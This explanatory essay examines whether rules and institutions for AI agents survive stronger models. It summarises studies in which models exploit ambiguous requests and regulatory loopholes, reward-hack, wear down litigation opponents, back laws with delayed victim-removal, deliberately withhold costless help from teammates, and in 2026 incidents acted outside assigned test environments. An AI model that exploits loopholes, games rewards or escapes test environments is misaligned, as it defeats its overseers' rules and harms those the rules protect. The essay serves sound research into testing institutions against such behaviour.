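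*VCG Under False-name Attacks* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2019) gives an example with two identical items and two bidders, each of whom needs both. The first bidder values the pair at 0.8 and the second at 1. If both bid honestly, the second bidder wins and pays 0.8, the value that the first bidder loses. If the second bidder instead poses as two people who each bid 0.5 for one item, both names win. Were either name absent, the first bidder would win the pair, for a value of 0.8. With both present, the other name wins an item for a declared value of 0.5, so each name pays the difference of 0.3. The second bidder therefore gets both items for 0.6 instead of 0.8.

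*Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* credits this observation to Sakurai and colleagues in 1999, more than two decades after economists proved that the auction was truthful. The proof was correct, but it assumed one bid per bidder, and online auctions had since made false identities much easier to create.

Once someone lists an action, theorists can analyze it. For example, splitting a bid between two names can raise what a bidder pays. If the rival wants only one item and values it at 0.4, a bidder who wins both items pays 0.4 in total with a single honest bid, but 0.8 with bids under two names. Gafni and colleagues prove that, with two bidders, honest single bids are an equilibrium if each bidder is at least two-thirds likely to want only one item. With three or more bidders, no such threshold guarantees this equilibrium for every distribution of values.

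The longer list of manipulations may still be incomplete. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) considers a bidder who submits bids under several false names and withdraws some of them after learning the outcome. An auction that withstands false names alone may not withstand this combination. Designers can keep extending the list, but they can't prove it is complete. The same difficulty underlies a recent theorem on incomplete contracts.

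### Why a trial without searching shows little

If no agent in a trial considers registering twice, all of them will keep to the quota whether or not the registry prevents it. The trial therefore shows how the agents respond to the fine but provides almost no evidence about whether the registry has a gap.

Suppose instead that each attempt has a small chance p of finding the gap, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.001, a trial of 100 attempts finds the gap 9.5 per cent of the time, but 10,000 attempts after deployment will almost certainly find it. If a stronger model raises p to 0.01, even 100 attempts find it 63 per cent of the time. For agents that never search, p is 0, and a longer trial won't find the gap.

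Real attempts to find gaps aren't independent. Copies of one model probably overlook the same gaps, which slows discovery, but an agent that finds one can tell the others. In 2026, agents from two developers acted outside their assigned test environments. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that some used methods other agents had shared.

Training can also raise p. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If an answer scores well because of a gap in the scoring rules, training makes it more likely too, although nobody asked for it. Researchers call this reward hacking.

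### Requests with two readings

An agent may notice a gap in a rule without exploiting it. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, examined separately whether models understand a loophole and whether they exploit it. They told models to keep as many objects as possible, such as gold rings or paper clips, but also to comply with a user who asked for "some" of them. Giving away one object fits the wording, though the user almost certainly wanted more.

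Llama 3.1 70B gave the user exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, because the ambiguous wording of the request allowed this. It hadn't misunderstood the request. When asked separately, it always recognised that the user wanted more than one. Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the ambiguity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet understood the request just as well but gave more than one. The models that exploited the wording did so regardless of what the objects cost or how many the models had.

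Another test used a rule that combined "and" and "or" ambiguously. Suppose a client pays 30 per cent tax if she "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity", and otherwise 10 per cent. She lives elsewhere, is unmarried and has donated. She pays 30 per cent if the donation is enough by itself, but 10 per cent if everybody in the higher bracket must live in Texas. Choi and colleagues also ran each case with the two rates swapped, so a model that always read the sentence the same way would average 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a model could do better only by changing its reading to suit its goal.

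They used the same kind of sentence as a scoring rule in a card game. In both versions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the ambiguity more than the other two proprietary models, but far less than it could have. Larger Qwen 2.5 models did so more than smaller ones. Qwen models trained on the long written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 generally did not. The card game gives clearer evidence because, in the tax version, many models thought the government would want the client to pay less tax, in which case a reading that favoured the client would not go against the government's wishes.

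Exploitation rose with size within the Qwen family, but overall ability alone can't explain why Claude was generous in one task and opportunistic in the other. The prompts gave the models the conflicting goal, and no user responded to a stingy answer. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the results don't show how often current models would do the same.

### Training models inside real regulations

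In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on reward alone leads models to find loopholes. They built 72 simulated regulated settings in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. For 32, they reconstructed real regulations as they stood before authorities closed known loopholes. Another 20 contained planted loopholes, and the last 20 retold those 20 in invented worlds.

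In each round of training, the model read the regulation and the scoring criteria and wrote several plans for achieving a high score. The instructions didn't mention loopholes. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated each plan into actions from a hidden list, worked out their consequences and calculated the score. When a plan exploited a loophole, the software added a rule to close it. Plans that broke an added rule earned no reward, so the model had to find another way to score. The other plans earned more the higher they ranked, with a bonus for beating the best score so far.

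Liu and colleagues' main model was Qwen3-30B-A3B. They compare reinforcement learning with three methods that generate the same number of plans without training the model. For the real regulations, they report what share of the later amendments would have closed a loophole the model found. They don't report what share of runs exploited a gap.

| Method | Amendments matched by the first strategy found | Amendments matched by all strategies |
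|---|---|---|
| one large batch of plans | 33.8% | 53.8% |
| repeated prompting, with new rules added | 31.9% | 42.8% |
| combining and varying earlier plans | 43.4% | 53.4% |
| reinforcement learning | 44.4% | 61.3% |

Of the strategies the trained model found, 90.9 per cent matched a real amendment. Another model did the matching and agreed with human judges on 93 of 100 sampled pairs.

More attempts clearly helped, and a large batch of them matched more than half of the amendments without any training. Training added 7.5 percentage points. In the invented worlds, training did worse than the untrained batch, matching 52.1 per cent of the known loopholes against 60.6 per cent. The real loopholes were already public, so the models may have memorized some of them. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that language models can produce loophole strategies when rewarded for results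 than that training gives them this ability.

The behaviour did carry over to new settings. Models trained only on the real regulations found more of the planted loopholes than models trained directly on the planted settings, by over 15 percentage points at best. That figure comes from the best of several saved versions of the model, so it overstates the advantage. Four other models also rediscovered between 46 and 52 per cent of the real amendments. Size made no clear difference among them, and Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters did almost equally well. Liu and colleagues tested no closed frontier models, so their results provide little evidence about the strongest agents.

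Attempts to reduce the behaviour had limited success. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring criteria by up to 20 delayed the first discovery but barely changed how many loopholes the model eventually found. In three high-stakes settings, the best change to the training procedure lowered the share of amendments matched from 70 to 57 per cent by making the model's plans less varied. The model often refused when asked directly for loopholes, but almost never when asked for a high score. When asked to criticise its own loopholes, it flagged only 37 per cent of them as exploitative.

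These defences all act on the model. Liu and colleagues did not test formal checks of the rules, expert review or monitoring after deployment. They treat the results as evidence of how such exploitation can arise, since the simulator leaves out much of how real institutions respond.

### Lawsuits that wear down the opponent

Some loopholes combine permitted steps in a harmful way. In Badhe (2025), *LegalSim*, a plaintiff and a defendant choose from 13 kinds of action, such as requesting documents, filing a motion or offering to settle, and a simulated judge rules with some randomness. Each step can be proper even when the sequence serves mainly to exhaust the other side's time and money. A complete analysis of the game would cover these sequences because the game lists every action, but the people who write a procedure may not foresee them.

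Badhe measures exploitation with a weighted score. The ratio of the opponent's fees to the agent's own counts for 35 per cent. Another 25 per cent depends on how heavily the agent burdens its opponent compared with itself, 25 per cent on settlement offers made with a weak case, and 15 per cent on avoiding sanctions. Four kinds of agent competed:

| Agent | Win rate, settlements counted as half | Exploit score, lenient judge | Exploit score, strict judge |
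|---|---|---|---|
| trained by reinforcement learning | 74.2% | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| learns which tactic to use, GPT-4o picks the action | 57.1% | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o alone | 43.3% | 10.92 | 10.38 |
| hand-written rules | 25.4% | 23.24 | 25.09 |

The agents with the highest win rates put the least procedural pressure on their opponents. So an unskilled agent can do a lot of harm within the rules, and training an agent to win doesn't always make it more abusive.

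But the measures are too rough to support much more than that. The fee ratio can become very large for an agent that spends almost nothing. Badhe flags any score of 0.6 or more as exploitative, yet two sides with equal fees and equally heavy burdens would each score close to 0.6 from those two components alone. The trained agent practised only against the hand-written rules. When all four agents played each other, it was rated almost as low as those rules, which conflicts with its high win rate.

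The reported averages don't support Badhe's further claim that stricter sanctions reduced exploitation. The mean exploit score was 24.63 when the judge was least inclined to impose sanctions and 25.69 when most inclined, a difference well within the uncertainty of the estimates.

### Agents that write their own laws

If agents can find gaps in other people's rules, they might also write rules with gaps that benefit them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) lets agents legislate in an extended version of GovSim, Piatti and colleagues' shared-resource simulation. Five agents fish from one lake for up to 12 rounds. In each round they can propose laws, written as short Python programs, that limit catches, move money or remove members. A checker runs each proposal on a copy of the current game and reports its effects. The agents then vote,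 and if a law wins a majority, the software runs it in every later round.

When fish were plentiful, 52.5 per cent of communities without laws lasted all 12 rounds with nobody starving, compared with 75 per cent of those with laws. The difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. When the lake couldn't feed everybody, the share was 0 per cent without laws and only 2.5 per cent with them.

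Rehm reports no case of an agent evading an enacted law, but the experiment didn't test for evasion. The software applied the limits and penalties itself, and agents could not take a second identity or hide a catch. Even excellent strategists could not have evaded a quota in this simulation by using two names.

The checker had a gap, however, because it tested each law only on the current state of the game. One law was meant to top up poor agents' accounts, but its author forgot to take the money from the common treasury, which broke the game's rule against creating resources. The law passed the check because no account was low enough at the time to trigger a payment. Another law passed five to none after the preview showed all five agents still in the game, but four of them were out two rounds later.

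Rehm then replayed one law to eight models in several versions. When the law would remove an agent at once and the preview named that agent, 8.3 per cent of votes were in favour. When the law would remove an agent only if stocks later fell, 54.7 per cent of votes were in favour. Adding a line that named the future victim reduced the second figure to 32.6 per cent.

About two-thirds of the voters on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, and 80 per cent did when they saw the full program instead of a summary, so the delay didn't work simply by hiding it. An agent that wanted to get rid of a rival would still have a much better chance with a delayed law. Rehm doesn't show that any author chose the delay for this purpose, so any agents that have benefited from the gap so far may have done so by accident.

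### Using strong agents to close the gaps

Designers can use capable agents too. Liu and colleagues suggest training a model on a proposed rule before it takes effect and treating the loopholes it finds as warnings. In their simulation of American drug-patent law, the model first found a gap matching one that Congress closed in 2003, then settlements like those the Supreme Court opened to antitrust scrutiny in 2013, and later practices like those that bills not yet passed in 2026 would restrict. A model that had read about these reforms could have produced the same list, so the result doesn't prove foresight. The invented worlds are a better test because their loopholes had no public history under those names, and the models still found more than half of them.

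Loopholes proved harder to close than to find. Liu and colleagues continued training for 100 rounds in five of the real settings, adding a new rule after each successful exploit. The best scores came early, but the model kept finding loopholes to the end. Many of the automatically written rules blocked only the wording of a strategy, and later plans used the same mechanism while complying with the new rules. Liu and colleagues therefore want human experts to check both the loopholes and the repairs. Badhe recommends testing legal procedures in simulation before adopting them, but doesn't test whether the proposed safeguards would close the gaps.

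A host that searches for gaps before launch also needs to search harder than the agents will afterwards. If its model has a 0.001 chance of finding a particular gap on each attempt, a search of 1,000 attempts will miss it 37 per cent of the time, and agents that make 10,000 attempts after launch with the same chance will almost certainly find it. If the host uses a stronger model with a 0.01 chance per attempt, a search of the same length will miss the gap only about once in 23,000 searches. That advantage may disappear when users get access to a model at least as strong, so the host would have to repeat its search with each new generation of models.

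## Whether institutions fail or improve as models get stronger

Stronger models should cooperate less where cooperation depended on weak play, and more where it serves their own interests. Experiments have found both. In a public-goods game with sanctions, reasoning models contributed far less than older chat models. But in a comparison of repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts, cooperation rose under most of these institutions when higher-earning models replaced lower-earning ones.

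### A group with sanctions and a group without

The decline comes from *Corrupted by Reasoning*, in which seven agents running the same model played a public-goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups, received 20 tokens, and chose how many to put into its group's pot. The software multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. Every agent also had another 20 tokens for a second stage. Members of the sanctioning group could spend these to reward or punish each other. Each reward token added 1 token to the recipient's payoff, and each punishment token removed 3. Agents in the other group kept their tokens.

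If all seven agents contribute everything and spend nothing on sanctions, each ends the round with 1.6 × 20 + 20 = 52 tokens. If nobody contributes, each ends with 40. The software renumbered the agents every round, so they could see what others had done but couldn't follow an individual from one round to the next.

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach ran the original version of the experiment with people in 2006. Their subjects at first preferred the group without sanctions but increasingly moved to the group with them.

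| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Choices of the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 18.3 | 92.9% in the final rounds | 1.66 | not reported |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

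The last two are reasoning models. The o1-mini agents contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of their decisions, while the Llama and GPT-4o agents never contributed that little.

### The price of deterring a free rider

When all seven agents are in one group, each token in the pot returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the agent that gave it. An agent that keeps all 20 tokens therefore gains

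20 × (1 − 1.6/7) ≈ 15.4 tokens.

Five punishment tokens would cost a free rider 15, slightly too little to deter it. Six would cost it 18, so the six other members could deter it by spending one token each. Rewards could also work if each full contributor received 16 tokens from the others and a free rider received none. If everybody contributed, each agent would give 16 tokens and get 16 back.

But if agents are told when the game will end, backward induction rules out both punishments and rewards among those that care only about their own payoff, as it ruled out punishment in Madmoun and Lahlou's public-goods game. Both would then work only among weak strategists or among agents willing to enforce the rules even when doing so lowers their own payoff.

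The prompts in this experiment gave the number of the current round but not the total, so the agents didn't know when the game would end. *Corrupted by Reasoning* notes that an o3-mini agent contributed its usual 10 tokens in round 15 without considering the end of the game, but the agent couldn't have known that this round was the last. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew a comparison of their own for the same reason.

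With an open end, able agents can sustain full contributions even without sanctions. Suppose everybody contributes 20 tokens until somebody gives less, and nobody contributes after that. A free rider gains 15.4 tokens once and then loses 52 − 40 = 12 in every later round. Contributing is the best response when

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 15.4/12, that is, when δ is at least about 0.56.

Groups of o1-mini agents mostly ended up near one of the game's equilibria, in which nobody contributes. They earned slightly less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished, and 7 tokens less than the Llama groups. So o1-mini's free-riding does not show that it understood the game better than Llama did.

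### Leaving instead of complying

One o1-mini agent joined the sanctioning group in round 1 and contributed 10 tokens. It ended the round with about −10.7 tokens, when it would have earned at least 32 without sanctions, and it attributed the loss to the other members' punishments. In round 2 it moved to the group without sanctions and contributed nothing, and it was still free-riding there in round 10. Its stated reason was that it could gain from others' contributions there without facing penalties.

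These sanctions were more than strong enough to deter free-riding, but the rules let an agent escape them by leaving. The agents also used the sanctions badly: when a member contributed half its tokens, they punished it so heavily that leaving became attractive. A better strategist would see the value of leaving at least as quickly, but it might also punish more sensibly and give others a reason to stay.

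Punishment also lowers the group's total earnings. Each punishment token destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from its target, whereas a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. GPT-4o's groups hardly punished, and earned almost exactly what their contributions alone would produce. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini contributed an average of 12.6 tokens, nearly as much as GPT-4o, but it punished far more and earned only 37.0, less than it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

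### Whether the sanctions produced the cooperation

If Llama contributed because it feared punishment, it should have contributed less when punishment became weaker. The experimenters tested this, with one run for each change:

| Change to the rules | Llama 3.3 70B's average contribution | o1-mini's average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| none | 18.7 | 5.4 |
| a punishment token removes 1 token instead of 3 | 18.8 | 6.1 |
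| a punishment token costs 3 tokens to impose | 18.5 | 3.3 |
| pot multiplied by 1.2 | 18.7 | 4.0 |
| pot multiplied by 2.5 | 18.8 | 1.4 |

When each punishment token removed only 1 token, the group needed 16 punishment tokens instead of 6 to deter a free rider, yet Llama's contributions didn't fall. Its cooperation therefore seems to have depended little on the strength of the sanctions. A host that saw Llama agents choose the sanctioning group and contribute generously could easily mistake the sanctions for the cause.

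Llama's written reasons suggest that it contributed as much from a mistake about the incentives as from generosity. In round 6 one agent argued that contributing everything would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". But each token it contributed reduced its own payoff by 0.77 tokens before any sanctions. GPT-4o classified the reasons agents gave for their contributions. Among the models whose cooperation grew over the game, 84.5 per cent of the reasons referred to maximising payoffs and only 1 per cent to moral considerations.

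The same Llama agent also reasoned that a large contribution might attract rewards. This may have been sound, since Llama's groups gave about 17 reward tokens for every punishment token. Contributing could have been in each agent's interest after all if the rewards went mainly to large contributors, but the averages don't show whether they did.

In the prompts, the experimenters also asked for the best strategy without specifying whether it should benefit the individual agent or the group. The o1-mini agents may have free-ridden because they assumed they should maximise their own tokens, while the Llama agents may have assumed a different goal. When the experimenters described the same game as a community project, the share of o1-mini's decisions that counted as free-riding fell from 69.3 to 45.7 per cent. That result also came from a single run, and the new wording invited agents to consider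 the community's success.

### More reasoning within one model

The chat and reasoning models in this experiment differ in training as well as in how long they reason. One comparison, of o3-mini at three reasoning settings, avoids most of this problem.

| o3-mini's setting | Average contribution | Decisions to contribute 5 tokens or fewer | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 9.3 | 7.2% | 43.7 |
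| medium | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| high (one run) | 12.6 | 29.5% | 37.0 |

Contributions rose with more reasoning, though behaviour at the high setting was erratic and payoffs fell. These results don't support a simple claim that reasoning makes models selfish.

Reasoning models also made elementary errors. In round 14, an o1-preview agent argued that contributing all 20 tokens would maximise its payoff whatever the others did, but it had calculated its payoff only for the case where it was alone in its group. With even one other member, each token returns at most 1.6/2 = 0.8 to its giver. In the next round, the agent again argued for contributing 20 tokens but contributed 10.

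Tewolde and colleagues cite *Corrupted by Reasoning* and a second study with a similar finding, Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), as evidence that current training for reasoning leads models to free-ride and act in their own interest. Their own experiments complicate that explanation. Gemini 3 Flash defected both with and without reasoning when it met a partner only once, and the two versions earned similar amounts under repetition, mediators and contracts. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even their non-reasoning models on text written by reasoning models. If so, turning reasoning off wouldn't remove what the model had learned from that text.

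### Withholding help that costs nothing

A stronger model might cooperate less because it finds a way to profit from defecting that a weaker model misses. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* removes that profit. Ten agents hold different pieces of information, and each needs four particular pieces to complete a task. Sending a piece is free, and the sender keeps its copy. The prompt tells every agent to maximise the group's total revenue, so an agent that withholds information disobeys its instructions.

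The experimenters compared eight models with a simple program that requests every missing piece, answers every request and submits each task as soon as it can. The program completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 per cent of that number, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 65 per cent, o3-mini completed 50 per cent, and o3, the more capable of the two OpenAI reasoning models, completed 17 per cent. Across the eight models, performance barely correlated with a public ranking of general ability (r = 0.16), but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate relationship.

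The experimenters then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, agents only had to ask for information and submit their tasks, so any shortfall reflected a lack of competence. When software made the requests instead, the remaining shortfall was meant to reflect unwillingness to help.

| Model | Ordinary game | Software answers requests | Software makes requests |
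|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 94.9% | 15.2% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 92.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 80.3% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 89.2% | 99.1% |

The o3 agents could do the work when they received information, but they held the group back by failing to send it to each other. The experimenters concluded from the agents' private notes that these failures were mostly deliberate. Withholding information earned the agents nothing, so a better ability to find profitable strategies can't explain it. OpenAI's reasoning models may therefore have free-ridden in the public-goods game partly because of a disposition that also appears when they have nothing to gain.

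The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. In the ordinary game, it sent truthful replies amounting to 94.6 per cent of the requests it received. When software made the requests, its performance fell to about a third of its usual level, even though this change should have helped. The software asked every listed holder for every missing piece in every round, so o3-mini may have struggled with the number of messages rather than refused to help.

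When the experimenters paid senders a small bonus for each truthful reply, models that had withheld information cooperated more. Models that lacked competence benefited more from explicit instructions about what to request, send and submit, which roughly doubled their performance. A host that knew only how many tasks its agents had completed couldn't tell which remedy it needed.

### Institutions that paid agents to cooperate

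Tewolde and colleagues provide the main evidence that institutions improve as models get stronger. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash in four social dilemmas, and the models made more than 50,000 decisions in all. The first two were the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public-goods game. The third was the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other's prices. The fourth was the trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

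Unlike the agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, each agent had a stated goal, which was to maximise its own points. In the repeated games, it also knew the probability that play would continue for another round. For mediators and contracts, each agent proposed a design, and the agents voted on which to use. An agent could still decline to delegate to the winning mediator or refuse the winning contract.

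The scores below use the same scale for all four games, where 0 is what agents earn when everybody defects and 1 is what they earn when everybody cooperates. The last column shows the score after simulated selection among the models.

| Institution | Six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| reputation, with the partner's own record | 0.321 | not tested |
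| reputation, with past partners' records too | 0.227 | not tested |
| mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| contract | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without an institution, nearly all the models defected nearly all the time. The exception was GPT-4o, which cooperated in about half of its choices, though it free-rode about 80 per cent of the time in the public-goods game. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, another version of GPT-4o contributed two-thirds of its tokens. That game was repeated and had sanctions, but the instruction to maximise points could still account for much of the difference. Pal and colleagues found that a similar instruction made several models defect almost always.

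The models' cooperation under these institutions is hard to attribute to kindness, because they defected as soon as the institution was gone. They cooperated when the rules made cooperation profitable, which is the behavior that an institution for self-interested agents relies on.

### Why selection counts against the worry

The last column comes from replicator dynamics, which models what would happen if users kept switching to whichever model earned more. It starts with the six models equally common. At each step, the software multiplies model i's share of the population by

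e^(0.1 × uᵢ),

where uᵢ is what the model earns on average against the current population. It then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. If one model earns a point more than another, its share grows by about 10.5 per cent relative to the other's in a single step. Tewolde and colleagues ran 1,000 steps, enough for even small differences in earnings to matter.

If cooperation depended on agents being too weak to exploit it, an exploitative model would earn more than its victims and spread. This happened without an institution, where selection drove out the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, and the score fell from 0.072 to 0.021. Under repetition, mediators and contracts, the models that cooperated successfully with each other spread instead.

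In one run of the public-goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B started as the second most successful model and finished as the second least successful. It did well while the population was mixed, but its earnings fell as other models became more common. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too generous at first, averaging 0.85 points in the mixed population, less than the 1 point each player gets when all defect. Its results generally recovered as Qwen3-30B and GPT-4o, which sometimes defected, became rarer.

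This is better evidence than a high cooperation rate among copies of one model, because it includes competition between models that play differently. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the institutions are robust against strong models.

### Strategies that selection cannot invent

Replicator dynamics changes only how common each model is. The software used the results of earlier matches, so the models didn't play again, learn from their losses or try new strategies. A strategy that none of the six models had used couldn't spread, however profitable it might have been.

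Suppose six models all play the repeated prisoner's dilemma patiently. They cooperate until a partner has defected twice in a row, and only then retaliate. All six earn the same, so selection changes nothing and the institution scores a perfect 1. Now a developer introduces a seventh agent that defects in every odd-numbered round and cooperates in every even one. It never defects twice in a row, so the patient agents never retaliate. With the continuation probability of 0.8, the expected totals are:

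| | Against a patient agent | Against an alternating agent |
|---|---|---|
| A patient agent earns | 10.0 | 4.4 |
| An alternating agent earns | 12.8 | 7.2 |

The alternating agent earns more than the patient agents against either kind of partner, so selection now spreads it until the patient agents almost disappear. Every agent then earns 7.2 points instead of 10. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested may retaliate faster than the patient agents do. But a score close to 1 after selection doesn't show this, because the score would also be close to 1 if no agent had tried the alternating strategy.

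The experiment's rules also differed slightly from those in the main theorem. To keep prompts short, Tewolde and colleagues showed agents only the last three rounds. For such shortened records, they prove that a cooperative equilibrium exists if the record is long enough, but not that it is subgame perfect, so the equilibrium may depend on threats that agents wouldn't want to carry out. Because the software enforced contracts on a short list of possible moves, the trials also couldn't reveal the kind of loophole that lets an agent register twice. Tewolde and colleagues leave tests of specially trained agents, or agents with extra planning software, to later work.

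### Reputation did not follow the pattern

Reputation raised cooperation much less than repetition did. In the experiment, the fuller records lowered the average score from 0.321 to 0.227. In theory they should help, because they let agents tell a partner that defected against a cooperator from one that was punishing a defector.

Much of the trouble began in the first round, before any model had a record. In the public-goods game and the traveller's dilemma, the models other than Gemini defected in 50 to 100 per cent of their first choices. The Gemini models cooperated more at the start and earned less as a result. With the fuller records, the reasoning version earned 0.95 points in the public-goods game, less than if every player had defected. Although the two Gemini models did best in the study overall, they had the lowest scores under this form of reputation.

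Agents did little better in later rounds. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler records, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.41 and then 1.32 as the continuation probability rose from 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.9, even though a longer expected future should make a good reputation more valuable.

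Showing agents more past rounds didn't help either. With fuller records, the average payoff was 1.54 when agents saw two rounds, 1.36 for three and 1.41 for four. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models handle long histories badly, and cite *The Memory Curse* (2026), which studies how longer recall erodes cooperation among language-model agents. If they are right, a host could weaken an institution by giving its agents more memory, even if the agents became no better at strategy.

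Models may still be able to use reputation despite these failures. In Zhu and colleagues' endless game, gossip was enough to make two reasoning models cooperate almost always. A written judgement of a partner's conduct may be easier for models to use than a table of moves.

### What changed between weaker and stronger models

Tewolde and colleagues tested two models from the same developer, GPT-4o and the much newer GPT-5.2. Their scores in the mixed population give a rough picture of which institutions benefit from a stronger model:

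| Institution | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | −0.13 | 0.14 |
| repetition | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| reputation, with the partner's own record | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| reputation, with past partners' records too | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| mediator | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| contract | 0.45 | 0.83 |

The newer model did much better than GPT-4o with mediators and contracts. The difference between the two is within the uncertainty of the estimates under repetition, and they hardly differ under reputation. GPT-4o lost points by cooperating with partners it met only once, but it often failed to delegate to a mediator when delegating would have gained it points. It sometimes identified one action as best and still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". A trial with GPT-4o would therefore have made mediators look less effective than they are.

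These scores measure what a model earns, not how much it helps others cooperate. A model can score above 1 under contracts because contracts move points between players. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, so some of its gain came from points other models lost.

Stronger models also improve these two institutions by designing them better. In the public-goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. In the trust game, most models achieved this only 50 to 67 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for Claude. One good proposal was often enough, since all the agents could vote for it. The mediators that failed in the traveller's dilemma and the public-goods game came mainly from GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and GPT-5.2.

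Sanctions are the only institution here under which the reasoning models did clearly worse than the chat models, and Tewolde and colleagues didn't test sanctions. *Corrupted by Reasoning* tested neither mediators nor contracts, and its agents had no stated goal. Its reasoning models date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since released stronger successors to every model in both studies. The opposite results could therefore come from differences in the institutions, the instructions or the generation of models. Training may matter too, since Affonso found opposite trends in different developers' models. To find out whether sanctions fail because agents become better strategists, an experimenter would have to give the same models the same goal under each institution and change only how well they can plan.

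## What a successful experiment shows, and which tests would show more

A host choosing rules for its platform usually has little evidence except a trial with current agents. If the agents cooperated, the host will want to adopt the rules. But the trial is weak support for that decision if institutions that work only because current agents are weak strategists would often pass it too.

### How much a pass is worth

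Suppose the host thinks an institution is as likely to be sound as weakness-dependent. In this example, whose numbers are invented, a sound institution passes an ordinary trial with probability 0.9, since agents sometimes play badly even under good rules. A weakness-dependent institution passes with probability 0.8, because the agents rarely notice what they could gain by defecting. After a pass, the probability that the institution is sound is

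0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

The trial has raised the host's confidence by only three percentage points. The host then pays for a search for profitable deviations. A weakness-dependent institution survives the search with probability 0.2, and a sound one with probability 0.85, because a searcher may profit from a partner's blunder and wrongly blame the rules. If the search finds nothing, the probability of soundness becomes

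0.53 × 0.85 / (0.53 × 0.85 + 0.47 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83.

The search is worth more than the trial because sound and weakness-dependent institutions respond to it so differently.

This calculation assumes that the two results are independent once we know which kind of institution it is. That would be wrong if the same model played in the trial and ran the search, because it would probably overlook the same deviations both times. Repeating the trial raises the same problem. Ten independent passes would raise the host's confidence to 76 per cent, but ten runs with a model that never considers the last round would raise it little more than one run would.

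### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that past behaviour is a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people adjust to the policy. For example, a government might notice that unemployment has been low when inflation was high, and raise inflation to create jobs. Once workers and firms expect the higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear. Economists responded by trying to base forecasts on things a policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences.

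A host that still relies on a trial after its agents are upgraded makes a similar mistake, although here the players change rather than the rules. The host can use only part of Lucas's remedy. An upgrade doesn't change the payoffs, so the host can still work out what a capable agent would gain by defecting. But an upgrade can change an agent's dispositions as well as its abilities, so the host can't treat either as fixed.

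Affonso warns that an organisation replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would be wrong to expect the same cooperation, and that no current deployment framework tracks such changes. But Affonso exaggerates the difference by saying the newer model would defect 33 times as often. By the paper's figures, defection nearly doubled.

### Calculating whether cooperation pays

Without running any agents, a host can check whether the behaviour it wants is an equilibrium. This check would have ruled out the ten-week database rule before the trial began. It can't detect loopholes or show which equilibrium the agents will settle on.

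The host can learn more by working out how much agents must trust each other for cooperation to be worthwhile. Take the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used so far, and let p be the chance that the partner cooperates until somebody defects. Otherwise the partner always defects. Compared with constant defection, cooperating loses 1 point in the first round and, if the partner is a conditional cooperator, gains 1 point in each later round. It is therefore worthwhile when

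p × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, that is, when p ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

With a continuation probability of 0.8, cooperating is worthwhile for an agent only if it thinks there is at least a 25 per cent chance that its partner is a conditional cooperator. With a probability of 0.55, that threshold rises to 82 per cent. Cooperation is an equilibrium in both cases, but in the second a little doubt about the partner is enough to make an agent defect.

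The host can also calculate exploitability, which for player i is

max u(s′, others) − u(s, others),

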